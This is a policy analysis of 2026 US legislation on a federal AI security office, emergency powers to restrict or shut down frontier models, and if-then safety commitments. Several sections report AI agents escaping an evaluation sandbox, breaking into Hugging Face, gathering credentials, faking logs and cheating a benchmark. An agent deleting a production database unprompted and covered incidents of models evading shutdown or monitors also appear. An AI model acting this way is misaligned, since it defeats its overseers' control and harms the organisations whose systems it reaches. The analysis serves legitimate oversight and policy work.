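| What it creates | CAISI, as a center in Commerce | A renamed CAISI, inside NIST | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
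| Who appoints the head | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | None |
| Fees | From large developers and licensed auditors, for most of the center's work | None | From large developers, for registration only |
| Special hiring | No fixed limit on numbers | Up to 15 experts | None |
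| Expires | After three years | After five years | No expiry date |

The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is the most generous text. Commerce would have 60 days to establish the center and three more months to appoint a director. It could hire scientists and engineers outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. That is far below what a frontier developer pays a good researcher but well above the usual federal scale.

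The $100 million is not guaranteed, because the bill only authorizes the spending. The appropriations committees decide each year how much to provide, which can be nothing. The fees may be more dependable, since the director could collect them to cover the cost of the center's duties and spend them without waiting for an appropriation. They would also shift part of the cost from taxpayers to developers. But an office that depends on fees from about half a dozen companies may become reluctant to upset them, even though the companies could not legally refuse to pay.

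The draft also responds, at least on paper, to the way officials sidelined CAISI in June. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Officials would not have to take the director's advice, but they would find it harder to say they had not received it.

Its main weakness is a lack of focus. The draft gives the director 27 duties, including developing tools to label AI-generated images and listing occupations for worker training. None of them mentions loss of control, which appears only in a separate section that would have developers report it as a critical safety incident. A short-staffed director could spend three years on these duties and not get to loss of control before the center expires.

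H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is a more modest version of the same idea. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text before the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials. It explicitly gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so it is nearly a pure case of minimal designation, except that it covers AI risks in general. It names cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons as examples, but not loss of control.

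Transformer reports that some committee members wanted nearer to $100 million, but a House procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The $20 million a year is therefore not the committee's estimate of what the work would cost. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, said the bill would let CAISI do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

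H.R. 9363 puts off the choice of department. The Secretary "may" study whether to move the center out of NIST, but could also skip the study. Commerce lost some control over the center's scope while the bill was in committee. Under the June 16 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Commerce alone would have defined which AI systems the center covers. The June 22 substitute would make it coordinate the definition with the Director of National Intelligence, the head of CISA and the White House science office. That should bring in better information about threats, but any of those offices could delay the definition, which is due within 180 days.

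The committee's flaw-reporting bill, H.R. 9333, would not create an office for loss of control.

The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, creates the new under secretary in one line of its definitions, which gives the title and requires the Secretary of Commerce to make the appointment. No section establishes an office, and the nine-part *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists none that would fund or staff one. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

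The workload would be heavy. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to issue regulations on what developers' safety frameworks must contain, how to license independent auditors, and which changes to a model or framework trigger further duties. All three would have to go through public notice and comment, which often takes agencies a year or more. The under secretary would also have to set up confidential channels for reports of incidents and catastrophic risks by the same deadline. If Lutnick took three months to find an under secretary, as the Great American AI Act draft would allow for CAISI's director, half the time would be gone before the appointee could hire any lawyers.

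Commerce can lend the office staff, and Congress often creates a job in one law and pays for it in another. But CAISI, the obvious source of staff, has little to spare, and the bill's duties for developers would take effect whether or not anybody was ready to receive their reports. The likely result is an office that is legally responsible for loss of control but can't do much about it. That might be worse than having no office, since Congress and the public would assume that somebody was watching.

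Trahan's November revision fixes one of these problems. It would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed official, like Commerce's other under secretaries. Confirmation gives the head more standing inside the government and lets senators ask publicly about loss of control before the head starts work. The President can still generally fire such officials at will. Confirmation also takes months, and the post can sit empty, as the top job at CISA has. A law that requires confirmation should therefore specify who runs the office in the meantime and let that person receive reports from the first day.

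### Does the office need a statute?

The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that an office is easy to close if no statute requires it. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, with members from government and industry. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but its 2024 report on a Chinese breach of Microsoft's email service still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. In January 2025, as the new administration took office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. It could end the board with a letter because no statute required the board to exist. The board was in the middle of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against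 American phone companies, and never finished.

CAISI is a counterexample, since it also had no statute but survived the same change of administration with a new name and new priorities. One likely reason is that developers find it useful. OpenAI and other companies publicly argued this year for preserving its role in evaluations. An office that reports on loss of control could not count on that support because, like the review board, it would sometimes have to tell the government that a powerful company had made an avoidable mistake. The bipartisan bill proposed in November would at least give a cyber and AI review board a basis in law.

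A statute can make abolishing the office a public act that needs a vote, and give the office legal duties that Congress can ask about. It would not guarantee that the office worked. Congress put CISA into law in 2018, and the agency still lost a third of its staff. The expiry dates in the Great American AI Act draft and H.R. 9363 would weaken the protection a statute gives. They would force Congress to review the center, which is sensible for a new field, but if Congress were deadlocked when the date arrived, the center would lose its legal basis without anyone having decided to close it.

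### The least an office needs

The statute should name loss of control as the office's responsibility, which would take only one added sentence in H.R. 9363. Otherwise, the office's few dozen staff will usually give priority to hacking, foreign models and image labels, because loss of control produces fewer incidents.

The office needs less money than the Great American AI Act draft would authorize. If each employee costs roughly $350,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $20 million would cover about 57 people and nothing else. Keeping one technically competent person on duty around the clock takes about five of them, since a week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40. Another ten or fifteen could analyze reports and follow up with developers. The rest of the money could pay for some lawyers, managers and computing, but not for testing every new frontier model in depth. A budget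 closer to Britain's would help with that testing. An office that receives reports from a handful of companies could therefore manage on about $20 million if it had no other duties, but CAISI has many.

The office needs a round-the-clock desk even though it cannot order anyone to do anything. OpenAI's own deadline for the most severe alerts is 30 minutes, and a federal office that did not read a weekend alert until Monday would add nothing in an emergency. The person on duty needs a security clearance, secure communications and a current list of whom to call at each developer, CISA, the NSA and the White House.

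Hiring would constrain the office more than money would. H.R. 9363's limit of 15 special appointments would barely cover the duty desk and a small team of analysts if every job needed a specialist the normal pay scale could not attract. The Great American AI Act draft would remove the same limit from NIST's existing hiring authority, and H.R. 9363 could drop its limit too, at little cost.

Finally, the office must be able to pass on a warning without permission. H.R. 9363 would let the director publish evaluations and write directly to the National Security Council, but a director whom the Secretary can replace may hesitate to do either. It would be safer to make the warning a legal duty, like the AI Incident Reporting Act's 48-hour notice to Congress. The duty should fall on the office's head or acting head, so that the warning would go out even if the Secretary were unwilling or the director's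 post were vacant.

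## How would standby powers to restrict a model work?

If an office can only issue warnings, the developer decides whether to act on them. Axios reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were using their message board to move through the company's network, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A standby power would let an official overrule a decision like that.

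The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes section 8 of the FRONTIER Act as the first provision in an introduced federal bill that would let someone turn off a frontier model. Section 8 would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

### Commerce's power under the FRONTIER Act

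The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The July U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must evade the control of its developer or user, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help somebody make or release a weapon. The power therefore covers some misuse as well as loss of control.

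The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be months away. A court might still insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning. The bill doesn't define "material", so it is unclear how likely the disaster would have to be.

Section 8 applies to every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. An order could stop all work on a model or only part of it, such as access for certain customers or use for certain purposes. It could also let the work continue if the company adopts specified safeguards. In July, for example, the Secretary might have let OpenAI keep testing its internal model as long as the test machines had no route to the internet.

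The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" and last up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step by explaining in writing why the risk was too urgent to allow it. To extend the restrictions, the Secretary would have to issue a final order while the provisional one was still in force. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding based on current facts.

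Suppose Commerce served a provisional order on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. If both sides used all their time, the ruling would come on April 10. The provisional order would lapse on April 15, so the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on April 15 would run until July 14.

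At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the Secretary would make the decision and could choose the hearing officer. The developer could not bring an ordinary challenge before an independent judge until there was a final order, in mid-April in this example. The federal district court in Washington would then have to expedite the case. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the judge suspended it. The judge could overturn it only for being arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, a test that favors the government.

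A company that broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 is weaker on how the Secretary would learn of a danger. The licensed organizations that assess the largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but this requirement would cover only about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Other developers' incident reports would go to the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have no duty to forward them to the Secretary, though one added sentence could create that duty.

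The Secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding but can ignore the advice. Section 8 has no delayed start date, so the Secretary could have the power to suspend a model before there is an under secretary to consult.

### Homeland Security's power under the AI Kill Switch Act

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. House draft of July 13 allows an order only once the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Such an incident occurs when a model:

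- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- enters a "loss-of-control scenario", the pursuit of an unintended goal.

Only the third item requires any harm. The last is very broad. In the August op-ed *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April because it had decided on its own to fix a credentials problem. If the underlying model was large enough, the deletion would probably count as a covered incident, and Homeland Security could issue an order to the company behind the model.

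The bill applies to models whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices. It covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties through an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. CISA would update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Homeland Security could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending a single account to shutting down the model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this, by inspection if necessary. Breaking an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, but there would be no criminal penalty.

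The sponsors make the power sound more graduated than it is. *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a "graduated response framework", and Lieu writes in an op-ed that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". Under the draft, the department only has to consider requiring companies to build graduated controls. An order must be proportionate, but officials would not have to try a milder measure first. The op-ed also describes the power as a response to models that pose "a catastrophic risk", a phrase the draft never uses.

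A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the draft doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary first. That gives it quicker access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act would. But the order has no expiry date, and the Secretary has no duty to lift it once the danger has passed.

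### The standing duty to keep a switch

The Kill Switch Act would also impose duties before any incident. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Failing to do either could cost up to $2 million a day, although a minor violation that the company corrected within 30 days would not count. The department could also issue subpoenas and investigate at any time.

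Supporters see the duty as central to the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters favored requiring companies to keep this ability. As he describes it, the question was whether companies should have a switch, so the result does not show how many voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to use it.

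CISA would have to write the shutdown rule within 90 days of enactment. It missed its deadline for the 2022 cyber-reporting rule, so the standing duty could take effect late. The emergency power does not depend on the shutdown rule, so for a while the government might be able to order a shutdown that a company had not prepared to carry out.

### The two powers compared

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
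|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident outside structured testing |
| Must something have happened? | No | Yes, but it need not have caused harm |
| Developers covered | Any that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Those that offer the technology to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous year |
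| What the official may order | Full or partial suspension, or conditions, covering development, deployment and internal use | Proportionate action, up to shutdown |
| Duration | 45 days provisional; 90 days final, renewable | No limit |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing and ruling within 30 days of a request | Answer within 5 days of a petition |
| Appeal to a court | After a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
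| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison if willful | $20 million a day |
| Duties under the power before a trigger | None | Maintain shutdown controls; report incidents |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Required, with no deadline |

Commerce could use its FRONTIER Act power before anything has gone wrong. If a company's own tests showed that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the tests were good enough to support a finding, Commerce could block the model's release. Homeland Security could not act under the Kill Switch Act in that case, because nothing would have happened outside a test.

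The Kill Switch Act is better suited to small warning signs than the FRONTIER Act. If a model in public use disabled its own monitoring and then did nothing harmful, Homeland Security could order the company to restrict it under the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to show that the model foreseeably threatened a disaster. To act early on loss of control, officials would need the FRONTIER Act for dangers that show up only in testing and the Kill Switch Act for minor incidents in public use.

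### Could Commerce have acted in July?

Section 8 applies only to frontier developers, and OpenAI almost certainly was one. The power covers internal use, so it doesn't matter that the internal model behind most of the intrusion was not for release. The agents' conduct also fits the definition of a catastrophic risk in two ways, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. It is harder to determine whether the scale of harm fits the definition.

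The actual harm was far below the threshold. There were no reported deaths or injuries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruders tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Neither company has reported a loss close to $1 billion.

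But section 8 concerns the harm a model could foreseeably cause, and the case for that is stronger. By July 12 the agents had administrator-level access to several Hugging Face computing clusters. They had also taken credentials for its databases, code repositories and cloud services across four regions. Many other companies download models from Hugging Face, so an agent that altered those files could have spread damage widely. In 2017 Russian hackers spread the NotPetya attack through updates to Ukrainian accounting software, causing about $10 billion in losses by US officials' estimate.

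The comparison has two problems. First, NotPetya's makers built it to destroy data, while the July agents were looking for test answers. Second, much of the cost of NotPetya was lost business, and the FRONTIER Act counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". The bill includes intangible property, so corrupted data might count, but a week of lost sales might not. The Kill Switch Act's wording, "economic damages", is broader.

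The Secretary could probably have defended a provisional order on July 12 if the information OpenAI published in August had been available then. Unsupervised agents had broken into a company at the center of the AI supply chain, and it would have been unreasonable to rely on them staying harmless. A final order would have been much harder to justify, because it required evidence of a material risk of a billion-dollar loss, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to cause damage.

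Neither Commerce nor OpenAI's security leaders knew any of this on July 12. By the time OpenAI announced on July 21 that it was responsible, it had begun stopping the test runs, and it later reported that it had quarantined the internal model's weights. That would have left little internal use to suspend. The government could have looked at GPT-5.6 Sol instead, since agents running on it had copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But those agents ran with reduced safeguards, so their behavior was weak evidence about the version customers used.

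### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered it?

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the sponsors' July 23 announcement cited the intrusion as an example of the danger the bill addresses. Yet OpenAI's lawyers could have argued on several grounds that the bill did not apply.

The bill requires that a covered company make "such technology" available to third parties. If that phrase refers to each model separately, the internal model falls outside the bill because OpenAI never offered it to anyone. That reading would also, oddly, exempt every new model until at least the January after its release, because the company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A court would probably prefer to treat OpenAI as a covered company because of its commercial models, and then apply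 the bill to everything it runs that is expensive enough. CISA could settle the question in its first rule.

The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is a bigger obstacle. The draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which helps the government, because OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI was still running ExploitGym during the break-in, and the agents were still trying to pass it, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that this was still a test, even though it had gone badly wrong.

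The bill covers the less dramatic events of May more clearly, because OpenAI traces the first message board and the first unintended internet access to training runs, and training is not normally a form of testing. If OpenAI had become aware of a covered incident by May 31, its 15-day deadline would have expired by June 15, more than three weeks before the break-in. Homeland Security could then have ordered a proportionate response, such as cutting the package server's connection to the internet.

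OpenAI might also have argued that the agents were pursuing the goal it had given them, a high score, by means it had not intended. The company's own account undercuts that argument, because it describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Some agents also faked parts of their logs, which sounds like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. If that happened outside a test, it would be a covered incident whatever the agents' goal was.

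Congress could remove most of this doubt by excluding only behavior that stays inside the controlled environment. Developers could still provoke bad behavior there without risking a shutdown order, but the exclusion would end if a model reached a system that the test was not supposed to involve.

A shutdown order would have added little on July 21. The duty to preserve weights and activity data would have been more useful, because the outside investigators saw only 18 days of activity. Homeland Security could also have subpoenaed records from May, whereas section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives Commerce no investigative power.

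The standing duty might not have changed much either, since OpenAI was able to stop the runs once it decided to. But the incident does support designing the switch carefully. By July 19 the agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. Shutdown controls that depended on such a cluster could fail when the company needed them, so CISA's rule should require controls that the model cannot reach.

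### Abuse against disfavored companies

An official could use either power to punish a company that had fallen out of favor. The concern is realistic, since hostility to Anthropic was one reason CAISI's new head lost his job in April. The current administration has also stretched emergency powers in energy policy. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that using an energy emergency to keep coal and gas plants open departs from historical practice and "rests on shaky legal ground".

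The FRONTIER Act has the better safeguards. Each order must describe the danger, state what would end the restrictions and, where possible, explain how the company could fix the problem. The Secretary must lift the order once its conditions are met or the risk has gone, and must answer a company's request to lift it within 14 days. Congress gets a copy of each order within three days. Final orders are public, apart from redactions, so competitors, journalists and voters could judge the reasons.

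Provisional orders are the weak point. The Secretary does not have to publish them, and courts can't hear an ordinary challenge before a final order. A hostile Secretary could therefore suspend a model just before its launch and let the order lapse after 45 days. If the rules are read literally, the Secretary would never have to defend that order in court. The Secretary could not issue a second order on the same facts, but a company in this industry can lose its lead in 45 days.

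The bill lets courts hear claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a company could challenge a particular order as punishment for its political speech. Judges are reluctant to read a law as blocking constitutional claims altogether, so the company might get a hearing, but it would first have to argue that the court has jurisdiction. Allowing a court to review any provisional order after two weeks would solve most of this problem and still leave the government time to deal with a real emergency.

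The Kill Switch Act would let a company get to court sooner but leave it less to argue. Models often do things their developers did not intend, so Homeland Security could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer whenever it wanted one. The company's main defense would be that the order was disproportionate, and the draft does not require the department to give the company written reasons. Adding a 30-day limit and requiring a written finding would make the power much harder to misuse and would delay the first order by no more than a few hours.

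Officials could also get much of what they wanted by threatening an order without issuing one. A company might accept an informal demand to avoid the publicity, and neither Congress nor a court would have anything to review. Neither bill has a procedural safeguard that addresses this.

### The only federal route

The FRONTIER Act's most ambitious safeguard against abuse is an exclusivity clause. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no federal actor, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under section 8. A developer could ignore an order issued on those grounds under another law, and could sue to have it declared invalid.

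This would make it harder for the government to improvise. Lieu complains that in June it had to use "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", and under the FRONTIER Act the courts might have blocked that. But whether the clause applies depends on the government's stated reason. An administration that cited foreign espionage, or a dispute over a federal contract, could argue that section 8 did not apply. The company would then have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, which is possible but slow.

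Exclusivity could also slow the response to an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that CISA, the FBI and the Pentagon would all respond to a rogue model while only Commerce could restrict it, and that the bill leaves them to work out how to coordinate. The problem is probably narrower, because the clause protects only a developer's own development, deployment and internal use. The FBI could still seize a criminal's servers, and CISA could still help victims defend their networks. But if the surest way to stop an attack was to make the developer turn off its model, everyone would have to wait for the Secretary of Commerce to act.

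The clause would also clash with the Kill Switch Act. Under section 8, no other law can authorize a restriction on these grounds unless it "expressly refers to this section", and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security might be able to shut down a model over a minor incident but not over an impending catastrophe. Courts might let the Kill Switch Act prevail if Congress passed it second, but adding a reference to section 8 to the Act would be a better solution.

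There is time to add one, because AI legislation has moved slowly. Lieu calls for quick passage in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but by mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Disruption to people who depend on the model

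Shutting down a widely used model would also shut down the products built on it. A hospital that used a model to sort urgent cases could lose it mid-shift because of something the model did at a bank. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* treats the bill as a business risk for executives who buy AI systems, and notes that developers might find a kill switch hard to build.

Both bills allow partial measures. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could suspend a model's hacking functions and leave the hospital's access alone, or set a compliance timeline that gave customers a few days to switch. But the Secretary would have no duty to consider who relied on the model. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security, when writing the rule on shutdown controls, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It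 does not require this for emergency orders, although an order that ignored such risks would be difficult to defend as proportionate.

A partial order is only useful if the company can carry it out. In June, Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so it had to cut off everyone. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce issue targeted orders but would not require anyone to build the controls needed to carry them out. The Kill Switch Act's standing duty would help supply those controls, which is a good reason to combine that duty with Commerce's power even if Congress rejects the rest of the Kill Switch Act.

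### Weights that have already been copied

Neither power can recall a model once other people have its weights. To limit the problem, the FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. An order also binds the developer's affiliates, its successors and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights before it was issued, and someone abroad who had stolen them would ignore it.

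The July incident was easier to end because OpenAI still controlled the model. If an agent had copied its weights to a rented server, an order to OpenAI would have stopped only OpenAI's copy. The government would have had to find the server, whose owner might not have known what was running on it.

Models that anyone can download present the same difficulty from the day of release. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an online service, so it would probably not cover a developer that only published weights. CISA could, however, consider the method of release when it updated the definitions. Commerce could block the publication of weights under the FRONTIER Act, but only if it decided to do so before the developer uploaded them.

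## What would if-then commitments look like in law?

Under a standby power, an official has to decide, often in a hurry, whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. An if-then commitment settles most of that decision in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes three parts: a tripwire capability, the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches it, and a delay if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

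### Tripwire, safeguards, delay

In Karnofsky's worked example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach a person with no relevant expertise until they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare. Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting such help. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it should not deploy or keep the model.

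No one can conclusively test whether a model has reached this tripwire, because that would involve releasing a weapon. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as biology exam questions. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't give useful advice on weapons, but one that does well may still be far from the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests show a model getting close. The size of the buffer depends on how accurate the tests are.

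If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. Safeguards take effect when such models arrive, even if that is next year. Until then, people who doubt the danger have to accept little more than the cost of testing. The framework suits a single catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control. It works less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents, which Karnofsky thinks is better handled by noticing and reacting. Minor deviations, such as an agent faking a screenshot, should go to a reporting office.

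### A loss-of-control commitment, written out

In the weapons example, a person is the danger and the developer can train the model to refuse. In a loss of control the safeguards have to hold the model itself, and they have to work during training, testing and internal use, well before any release. A commitment might read:

- If a model, working as an agent inside a sealed copy of the developer's network, gains access it was not given or disables its monitoring in at least one of 20 attempts,
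- then the developer may run it with tools only on machines that have no route to the internet, with software checking its reasoning and actions on every run, staff who can stop it within 30 minutes of an alert, and shutdown controls and weights that the model's accounts cannot reach;
- and if any of these safeguards is missing, the developer must stop running the model with tools, and stop training it further, until an outside assessor confirms that all of them are in place.

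The one-in-20 figure is only an illustration. A bigger difficulty is that the test itself can cause the accident. Asking a model questions about biology can't release a virus, but the July intrusion at Hugging Face began inside a hacking test. A developer should not test whether a model can escape by putting it in a weak sandbox. The safeguards therefore need to be in place before the real test starts, triggered by an earlier and safer signal, such as the previous model's results or a score on ordinary programming tasks.

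OpenAI would have failed this commitment in two ways in July. Its test machines could reach the internet through the package server, and it had not switched on the software that checks a model's reasoning. But rules are easy to write in hindsight. Someone drafting the same commitment in 2025 might have listed the escape routes known at the time and left out package servers. Broad wording, such as "no route to the internet", would have worked better than a list.

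The commitment also does not depend on predicting how a model will behave. OpenAI would have had to close the network whether or not it expected its agents to cheat. This is an advantage over rules triggered by bad behavior, because that behavior may itself be the accident the rules are meant to prevent.

### The record of voluntary promises

Companies started publishing such plans in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one. The plans have had some effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold in its plan, so it applied stricter security and tighter filters against weapons advice, which is roughly how Karnofsky proposed the buffer should work.

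In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment in place since 2023 to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for delay, but only if the company believes both that it is leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

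Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It added that the results of capability tests had been ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change. In his 2024 paper, he had recommended that voluntary commitments include an escape clause for a developer about to be overtaken by a less careful rival. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

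One company's decision can't show what all the others would do. Still, Anthropic was among the developers most committed to the idea, and it kept the safeguards it could sustain while giving up the promise that might have made it lose its position. Karnofsky had predicted that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Anthropic's reasons are also a good argument for a law, which would put its American competitors under the same rule, although it would do little about developers abroad.

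### Three ways to write the rule

A law can make companies keep the promises they choose, tell them what the promises must cover, or make the promise for them.

| Who writes the rule | Examples | What the government can enforce | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | California's S.B. 53; FRONTIER Act, section 4 | The company's own published plan | Tripwires, safeguards, whether to delay and when to change the plan |
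| An agency | FRONTIER Act, section 3; in a stronger form, the SAFE AI Act | Minimum contents of the plan; under SAFE, safety standards | Under FRONTIER, most of the substance; under SAFE, how to meet the standards |
| Congress | AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, in part | A fixed trigger and a fixed consequence | How to build the safeguards |

### When the developer writes its own

S.B. 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would impose the same duty nationally on developers that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. They would have a year after enactment to comply, and each day of a violation could cost up to $1 million.

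These laws enforce whatever the company has written. If a company writes in its framework that monitoring software will run during every test, a test without it breaks the law. If it writes only that it will take appropriate measures, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation, so company lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording. A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for S.B. 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

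Companies can also set different tripwires for the same danger. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta's framework requires safeguards only when a model has every capability needed to carry out a threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has some of them. Two similar models could therefore be treated differently even though both companies obey the law.

The developer can also change its own commitments. The FRONTIER Act gives a company 30 days after a significant change to its framework to publish a justification. If a model reached a tripwire, the company could raise the tripwire, continue its work and justify the change a month later. S.B. 53 has a similar rule, which had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Congress could close this gap by requiring 30 days' notice before a company weakens a tripwire or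 a safeguard.

The July text has another, seemingly accidental gap. It lists what a framework must cover, including the company's risk thresholds, its tests against those thresholds and its review of "such mitigation" before it deploys a model or uses it internally. But the only earlier item that mentions mitigation is about adopting widely accepted practices, and no item covers which safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches a threshold. The draft therefore requires the "if" but not the "then", apart from a general statement in the definitions that a framework should mitigate catastrophic risks. S.B. 53 has two clauses short enough to copy. The first fills this gap by requiring the developer to describe how it applies safeguards in response to its test results. The second requires it to describe how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight,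 which is the nearest either list comes to naming loss of control.

### What independent verification adds

Outside audits would make vague frameworks harder to defend. The FRONTIER Act would require every developer large enough to need a framework to also pay for an annual audit of whether it had substantially complied with that framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and its fee could not depend on the result.

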